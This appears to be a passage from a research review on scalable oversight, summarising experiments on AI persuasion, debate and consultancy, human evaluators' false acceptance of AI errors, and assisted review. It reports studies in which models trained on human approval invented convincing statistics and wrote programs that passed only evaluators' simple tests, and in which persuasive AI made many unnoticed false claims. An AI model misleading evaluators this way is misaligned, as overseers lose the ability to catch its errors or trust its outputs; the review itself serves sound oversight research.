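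The AI systems' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool. Without those limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which works out to one claim every 23 seconds, including the time the other person spent typing. Participants barely noticed when the claims were wrong. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

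### Does persuasive skill carry across subjects?

Persuasion can cause oversight to fail in many fields at once only if AI systems are persuasive in most fields. The AI systems were more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten policy questions, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

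Prior knowledge of the issue gave people a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. That difference of about a quarter isn't enough to suggest that specialists would be immune, though knowing more than other people about a public issue is far from specialised knowledge.

Any adult can have an opinion on all of these subjects. The method of making many claims quickly should work on technical subjects too, since AI systems can produce claims about chemistry as fast as claims about housing. But a chemist might recognise two of the 37 claims as wrong and distrust the other 35, which a member of the public discussing housing policy is less likely to do. It is still unknown whether persuasive skill works on the people who know most in a field.

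### Changing an opinion and getting an error approved

A shift in political opinion also differs from a false acceptance. Most policy questions have no correct answer, and someone who changes her mind after hearing true facts has made no mistake. The participants had volunteered for a conversation and nobody had asked them to check anything, whereas an evaluator's job is to look for errors. An evaluator can reject a whole contract because of one bad clause, but a persuader who makes one weak argument among 37 can still shift opinion.

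In other ways it is easier to get an error approved than to change an opinion. A persuader has to move people away from what they already think, whereas an evaluator who approves nearly everything will approve an error unless something makes her suspicious. The influence on her also doesn't have to last beyond the approval. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect that fades like this could still lead a hospital to sign a bad contract the same afternoon.

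The size of an opinion shift therefore can't be converted into a rate of false acceptance. Experiments in which people must choose between a right and a wrong answer come closer to measuring that rate.

### One adviser who may be wrong

In a consultancy experiment, a single expert argues for one answer to a question, and a judge who knows less asks the expert questions and then decides. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary use of AI has the same structure, because a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

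If half of the answers are wrong, the judge's accuracy is

½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

A judge who accepts everything scores 50%, the same as one who flips a coin.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 19 people at New York University, mostly from its debating team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the expert had read and the judge had not. The expert could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. With human experts, judges were right 74% of the time. Experts who argued for the wrong answer fooled them in 40% of cases.

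GPT-4 was much worse than human experts at deceiving the judges, and fooled them in only 13% of cases. But the judges also accepted only 74% of its correct answers, compared with about 88% of those from human experts. These rates imply that judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with GPT-4 (a sensitivity of about 1.8, compared with 1.4 with human experts), and also more reluctant to believe it. With fewer than 100 sessions of each kind, part of the difference may be chance. Still, it suggests that some of the early safety of AI advice came from AI systems being unconvincing when they were wrong. By 2026, they were more persuasive than champion debaters.

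In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI consultants more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. AI judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones. The judges therefore lost sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more trusting, right and wrong answers would both have benefited.

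These experiments probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary advice, since developers don't usually instruct their products to argue for wrong answers half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not force its consultant to do so, on the grounds that this makes consultancy look weaker than it is.

*Confirmation bias* reports an experiment with more realistic odds. Its 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model, which was right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always taking the model's answer. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both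 answers. They did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but no better overall.

### Two advisers who disagree

Reading both sides is a simple form of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers. The method depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. If that is true, an adviser that gets better at arguing becomes less of a threat, because its opponent improves too.

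Michael and colleagues found that with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, and needed about two-thirds as much text. When consultancies ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem was that a dishonest expert had withheld the decisive evidence, which an opponent in a debate can produce. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate was no better than consultancy, partly because GPT-4 repeated itself and often failed to answer its opponent.

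Khan and colleagues used the same kind of stories and a more capable model, GPT-4 Turbo. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when debaters became more persuasive but fell when consultants became more persuasive.

### Results by type of task

Debate has worked less well on real-world claims than on stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In a few conditions, people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy. About half of these participants began with a false belief about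 the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19.

| Study | Task | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Stories the judge can't read | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge can't read | 60% | 78% | 88% |
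| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | Not comparable | 1.3% worse than before | 70%, or 6.9% better than before |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology claims | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

In Carro's experiment, debate significantly improved people's judgement, but only to 58% accuracy, not far above chance. After consultancy, they did no better than chance.

One likely reason for the difference is that judges in the story experiments could read quotations confirmed by software and check whether they supported a claim. Carro's debaters had three turns of at most 100 words, and the judges had to weigh one confident assertion against another. The judges also differed. Michael's were mostly trained in argument, Khan and colleagues tested 30 candidates and kept 21, and Carro's were online participants who each judged a single case. Nobody has separated the effect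 of the task from the effect of the judges.

If checkable evidence is what matters, debate should delay oversight failure most in fields where an opponent can point to something the judge can inspect, such as a line of code or the text of a statute. It should help less with forecasts or business strategy, where evidence is harder to check. Equally persuasive AI systems would then be easier to oversee in some fields than in others, even with the same judge.

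Tests with AI judges also suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared the methods across many kinds of question. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%, but most other models gained little or got worse.

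Debate doesn't remove the judge's own limits. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes. Both kinds of mistake are failures of attention or patience rather than knowledge. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring judges to wait for another round, which would take more time.

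Combining judges' votes helped in Carro's experiment. When the researchers grouped people and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. This fits the earlier finding that voting helps when individuals are right more often than wrong. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Individual judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An organisation that relied only on them would have to settle nearly three-quarters of its cases some other way.

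## Experiments in which people check AI answers

AI developers train their products to win people's approval. If people often approve mistakes, this could have a similar effect to telling the products to argue for wrong answers, which developers don't do but researchers did with the advisers in the consultancy experiments. Several experiments have measured how often people approve mistakes by having them judge AI answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong.

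### Approval before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an AI system's mistakes harder to spot. One small language model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote Python programs to solve puzzles. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because readers without a time limit had already determined the right answer to each question, and each puzzle came with an average of 34 tests.

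The researchers trained the models on signals that imitated human approval. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. For the reading questions, one version of the training used a model that predicted evaluators' verdicts on earlier arguments, and another used a model that predicted which answers people prefer on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI systems.

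The researchers then recruited 35 freelancers for the reading questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python well for the programs. Evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs. They earned more for correct verdicts.

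Training barely improved the models' answers but made people approve them more often. False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions, from 41.0% to 65.1%, and by 18.3 points on the programs, from 29.6% to 47.9%. With the Chatbot Arena signal, the increase on the reading questions was 23.5 points. In the first reading experiment, 58.5% of all verdicts were wrong after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

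The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as made-up statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

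Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer checking programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540). When the researchers trained the models on correct answers instead of imitated approval, evaluators accepted far fewer of the models' mistakes.

The similar rise in two such different tasks is evidence for a shared cause. Judging a program takes specialised training that understanding a passage does not, and the two groups made different mistakes. The readers believed invented evidence, and the programmers trusted simple tests. But both groups had too little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute covers a fifth of that in three minutes. Ten minutes is also short for testing a difficult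 program thoroughly. Both groups had to rely on signs of quality they could check quickly, and training had rewarded the models for producing those signs.

But two tasks are weak evidence for a failure that might happen in dozens of fields. If training were equally likely to raise or lower false acceptance in each field, for unrelated reasons, false acceptance would still rise in both of two fields one time in four. The shared cause could also be the training method. In both tasks the researchers trained a model against a copy of human judgement, which would expose any weakness the evaluators had, whether it came from lack of time or lack of knowledge. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary their evaluators' ability or the time limits, so the results don't show whether a professional programmer, or a student given an hour, would have accepted as many wrong programs.

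### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how the models were trained. The training software cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The model that scored the answers was not given the passage, so it could reward persuasive arguments but could not check whether the answers were correct. When they repeated the training, the resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

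They then reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena signal, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. They also found that the software cut off about a third of the programming puzzles, but they didn't rerun the programming training or the human evaluations.

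The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that such training creates an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice. Their rerun suggests that a model that can work out the right answer gains more approval by giving it than by bluffing. If so, the problem should be worst in fields where AI systems lack the information or skill to be right, and AI will catch up at different times in different fields.

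The human verdicts are still evidence about evaluators. People with three minutes accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that argued well but had rarely been given enough of the passage to determine the answer. People evaluating an AI system that writes smoothly about a subject it handles badly are in much the same position.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on human feedback made a model more pleasing and less straightforward. After training, more than 80% of the answers received the top rating for satisfaction, but misleading language became more common both in a simulated marketplace and on political questions. On the political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. The experiment measured the language of the answers, so it doesn't show whether more people would have accepted a false claim.

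### People and a chatbot together

An earlier experiment gave more hopeful results. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed giving non-specialists AI help with tasks that only specialists can do alone, and in 2022 Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version of her idea. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chatbot that often made mistakes. Five answered exam questions from many subjects, up to professional level. The other five answered questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a five-minute limit.

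| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. Participants learned to trust its facts more than its reasoning, to ask the same question in several ways, and to restart the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. However, when the group gave its highest possible confidence to an answer on the exam questions, it was right only 81% of the time.

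The figures leave out one person from each group who did very well without help. One, who seemed unusually good at trivia, scored 84% on the exam questions. The other, who seemed unusually good at speed-reading, scored 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues removed them because the experiment needed people who lacked something the model could supply. But the speed-reader's score shows that "shared" limits are not equally strict for everyone.

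Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could see which of their methods were working. Evaluators of deployed AI systems seldom get this feedback.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts of these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The gap was wider when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, at 3.6 against 5.8. Longer conversations might have been expected to do better if people had succeeded by cross-examining the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

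This strategy can produce a large gain without any skill at judging AI. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, so she gets about 55 right. A chatbot alone gets 60 right, and is as accurate on the questions she knows as on those she doesn't. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the chatbot on the other 60, she gets 40 + 36 = 76 without noticing a single mistake on a question she couldn't answer herself. These numbers are invented but close to the real ones. If the chatbot improves to 95 out of 100, she gets 97, and adds only two points to the chatbot's score instead of 16.

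The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy. They probably asked more about difficult questions, which they would be more likely to get wrong even if asking helped. The strategy also can't explain the gain on the story questions, since nobody knew the stories in advance. On those questions, participants often asked the chatbot for a quotation and searched the text for it, and the number of messages was unrelated to success. Some of the gain therefore came from checking the chatbot's answers, in a task where the evidence was on the screen.

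*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a similar gain in medicine. Students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either students alone or the model alone. The students may have recognised the model's mistakes, or they may have known some things it didn't. Either could produce the same total score, but only the ability to recognise mistakes would help much in overseeing a model that knows more than the student.

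### When evaluators know little of their own

Recchia and colleagues' own experiments used questions about law, medicine and Lojban that participants would rarely know how to answer. In the first, the 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes per question, but would have done better by always taking the model's answer. When asked directly, the model was wrong on one of each person's four questions.

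Only 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) got that question right, and some of them did so without careful evaluation. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, the person clicked the right option by accident, broke the rules by looking the answer up, already knew it or succeeded without learning anything useful. The remaining 40 people, about one in five of the 192, caught contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the right answer together from them.

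When the model was right, about 82% of the final answers were right. Together these rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.6. The judges who questioned GPT-4 about stories and could read quotations checked by software had reached about 1.8. Telling half of the participants about a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave evaluators more time and better sources. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the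 48 questions.

Participants who received the list were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. The people without the list must therefore have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. Since GPT-4 gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, they rejected wrong answers at nearly three times the rate of right ones. The answers they accepted were thus more likely to be right than the ones they rejected, but they still scored no higher than if they had accepted everything.

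Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many seem to have treated the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The suggested research questions were little help, since experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In a second wave of the study, participants could earn another $15 for each question they got right, and their confidence in wrong answers still grew.

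These evaluators had twenty minutes for research, compared with three minutes in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, so lack of time alone is a poor explanation for their errors. They were more like the historian who reads a flawed proof carefully and approves it. But the time was of some use. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen GPT-4's answers. Participants in the first study had started at 55% on comparable questions.

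The scores of those ten people also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for the people who saw GPT-4's answers without the list. Two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main study, and two others did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to measure the spread accurately, but seeing the same AI answer seems to have made evaluators more alike, which could lead people with different knowledge to make the same mistakes.

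The study is only a weak test of whether expertise helps. Sixteen participants had experience in medicine and ten in law. Neither kind of experience significantly affected the results, but the analysis counted medical experience even on the law and Lojban questions. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts may not show confirmation bias this strong.

### Doctors and faulty advice

Medical trials vary expertise more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

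| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists were within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be correct, but those with moderate experience were only five points more accurate than the beginners. A hospital that measured its staff only on days when the AI was working well would not discover which of them could manage when it wasn't.

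Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, the AI was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 cases is a high rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The suggestions were also only categories, without the fluent reasoning that a language model supplies. The review says it is plausible but untested that such reasoning would make doctors more trusting.

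Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. It also describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. People deferred more when an answer was harder to verify, and explanations sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations. Specialists may therefore have a smaller advantage in fields where even they find answers hard to verify.

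Specialists may also be less exposed to AI errors because they rely on the AI less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses for rare blood diseases made less experienced physicians more accurate but did not help specialists. The gains shrank sharply when the model's answers were biased. The model's errors can do more harm to the accuracy of physicians who depend on it, because specialists who would have reached the same diagnosis alone have less reason to follow it.

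Similarly, cardiologists overseeing AMIE, a medical language model, caught most of its errors in a trial on complex heart cases. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, but the combined work of cardiologist and model contained fewer errors overall. Many of the model's errors were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and the model corrected itself when cardiologists asked about an error. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out errors that were too subtle for them to notice.

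Most of these trials are too small to show how the benefit or harm of AI changes with seniority. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared 42 intermediate and senior physicians and found no statistically significant difference between the groups (P = 0.10), but it cautions that this is not evidence that they benefited equally.

### Do specialists fail later, or only less often?

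The main results on false acceptance are these:

| Field | Evaluators | Time allowed | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (Wen and colleagues) | 35 freelancers | 3 minutes | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after |
| Programming (Wen and colleagues) | 10 students who knew Python | 10 minutes | 29.6% before training, 47.9% after |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues, first study) | 192 online participants | No fixed limit; median about 7 minutes | At most 62.5% |
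| Law, surgery and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues, second study) | 106 freelancers | About 20 minutes | Charted, without a stated figure |
| Mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Inexperienced radiologists | – | At most 80.2% |
| Mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Moderately experienced radiologists | – | At most 75.2% |
| Mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Very experienced radiologists | – | At most 54.5% |

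The figures marked "at most" include people who were undecided or who gave a wrong answer of their own. The rows also come from different AI systems with different error rates, so a comparison between rows from separate studies is weak evidence about the fields themselves. It does not show, for instance, that radiologists are worse at checking than students of computer science.

Only the last three rows differ mainly in expertise, and they suggest that specialists fail less often. They don't show whether specialists also fail *later*, as models improve, because each trial of doctors used one AI system at one time. Suppose that specialists accept 20% of a model's wrong answers and non-specialists accept 50%. That gap is compatible with expertise delaying failure by very little or by a lot. The delay would be short if specialists accepted 48% of the next model's wrong answers and non-specialists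 accepted 55%, and much longer if the figures were 22% and 70%.

The additive model of checking skill gives a rough estimate of how long the advantage of experienced radiologists might last. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were 0.74 standard deviations ahead of the least experienced, in signal detection units. On the same scale, training the AI raised false acceptance by about 0.62 on Wen and colleagues' reading questions and by 0.48 on the programs. If the two experiments were comparable, a radiologist's years of experience would offset slightly more than one round of such training. They are not closely comparable, because the radiologists judged images and the training had flaws that probably exaggerated its effect. If each round had a smaller effect, the same expertise would last longer.

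A little evidence suggests that specialists and lay people do not fail equally. The Boston consultants who accepted GPT-4's errors were specialists in their own field, but the experiment had no non-specialists to compare them with. None of these trials had lay people and specialists judge the same AI writing under the same time limits, so they don't show how far knowledge protects people against fluent text.

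### What a test of timing would need

To test whether oversight fails in one field after another or in many at once, a study would have to follow the same evaluators across several fields and several generations of AI systems. The existing experiments do only part of this. Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge two versions of a model, but in only two fields and with a different group for each. Recchia and colleagues had the same people work across several fields, but with one model per study and almost no specialists. Dratsch and colleagues varied expertise, but within one field and with a simulated AI.

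Using the same evaluators in every field matters because people differ a great deal. If the programmers in a study happened to be more careful than the lawyers, a difference between the two fields could come from the people rather than the work. The best design would have chemists, lawyers, programmers and doctors each check work from all four fields. Comparing each person's results in her own field with her results in the other three would then show the effect of specialist knowledge.

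The researchers would need about 96 independent verdicts on wrong answers to estimate the rate of false acceptance to within roughly ten percentage points. Four fields, three generations of models and two kinds of evaluator make 24 combinations, so the test would need about 2,300 verdicts on wrong answers for all of them, and as many on right answers to measure sensitivity. At 20 minutes per verdict, that is about 1,500 hours, or a little less than a year of one person's full-time work. The test would take longer if verdicts by the same person were correlated, as they probably would be. With a ten-point margin of error, it could detect a gap like the one between the radiologists, but not a gap of five points.

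Experiments should also include a comparison group that receives no faulty advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which one group of doctors receives erroneous recommendations and another receives error-free ones. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether a doctor got a case wrong because of the AI or because the case was hard.

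Waiting for new models would take years, and evaluators would gain experience in the meantime. Researchers could instead save successive models' answers to the same questions and show them to evaluators in random order within a few weeks. The questions would have to be hard enough that the newest model still makes mistakes. These mistakes should be the model's own rather than planted ones, because the errors that remain in stronger models may be harder to notice.

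Such a test would show a broad wave if sensitivity dropped towards zero in most fields between the same two generations of models, among specialists as well as non-specialists. It would show staggered failure if specialists kept their sensitivity two or three generations longer in some fields than in others. Converting generations into years would still require estimating how soon each field adopts new models, which a laboratory test can't measure.

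## Trials of assisted review

Assisted review might loosen the limits that evaluators share, which the argument for a broad wave treats as fixed. The toxicologist lacked only time, so an assistant that told her to look at page 37 would have been enough. That kind of help does less for the historian with the flawed proof. If an assistant told him that a step was invalid, he would have to trust the assistant, just as he trusted the proof.

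With assistance, the point at which oversight fails could therefore depend on evaluators' specialised knowledge, so oversight would fail at different times in different fields. But if evaluators in every field rely on similar assistants, they may start to make the same mistakes.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

Most early research on combining people with AI tested only whether the combination performed better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better. The loss was clearer in the older studies. According to *Confirmation bias*, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

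The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. One experiment used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

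If so, adding people stops improving on the AI's accuracy in each field at about the time AI overtakes the evaluators there, which suggests that oversight fails in different fields at different times. But a combined score below the AI's own doesn't necessarily mean that oversight has failed. Evaluators can reject wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones and still score slightly below the AI, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers did.

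In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated its analysis to cover only generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and the results vary widely between studies. Still, the pattern seen with mostly older kinds of AI also appears with generative AI.

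### Giving people the cases that AI is unsure about

Evaluators can save time by judging only the cases in which an AI checker lacks confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence.

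The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of several people was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The time saved may matter more than the gain in accuracy, since people would need to judge only about one sentence in seven. If evaluators' workload doubles every four months, a sevenfold reduction delays the point at which they run out of time by about 11 months, or by about 20 months if the workload doubles every seven months.

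The saving depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 1,586 questions about science, facts, long texts, reasoning and deception. It raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception questions, the AI was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so its confidence was no help in identifying which cases needed a person.

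### Showing people the assistant's work

An assistant can also help people with the cases they do judge. Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work on the sentences it was unsure about. Search results and quotations from web pages raised the average person's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the verdict and reasoning were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

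Combined accuracy was 91.3% with majority votes from people who had seen the evidence, compared with 89.3% with unassisted votes. Part of that gain probably came from practice, because the unassisted votes came from an earlier round. In a later round, when people from the same pool had more experience, combined accuracy reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped people, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than unassisted people.

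Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI a "moving target". Their participants were not professional fact-checkers, but if practice makes this kind of assistance less useful, specialists may gain less from it than novices. Assistance would then narrow the gap between well-informed and poorly informed evaluators, so oversight would fail at closer dates in different fields.

### Opportunity and risk

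In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues tested assistance on a wider range of tasks that resemble oversight. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets in six domains. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The AI models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

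Human committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often failed on different questions. Shi and colleagues call the share of questions where only the people are right the opportunity, because taking their answer there would correct the model. The risk is the share where only the model is right, so taking the people's answer would introduce a mistake. The accuracy of any method for choosing between them is

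model's accuracy + share of questions where it takes a correction − share where it takes a mistake

The opportunity with Sonnet was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to take would have scored 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

People and Sonnet still made many of the same mistakes. Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, people would have answered 62.5% of those questions correctly, or 21.7% of all questions. The actual share was little more than half that.

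These figures apply to tasks on which AI still makes many mistakes, because Shi and colleagues left out datasets where a screening model scored 70% or more. They most often rejected a dataset because the model was already nearly perfect on it. People have much less to correct in fields where AI does that well.

### Fewer corrections with assistance

Shi and colleagues then compared two kinds of assistance with no assistance. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

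Assistance hardly changed overall accuracy. The committees scored 62.5% without it, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On the questions the model got right, it rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks.

The published rates imply the following split for Sonnet:

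| | People alone | People with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

Assistance reduced the risk, but it cut the opportunity nearly in half. With assistance, even a perfect method for choosing between the two answers would reach only 72.4%, down from 78.0%.

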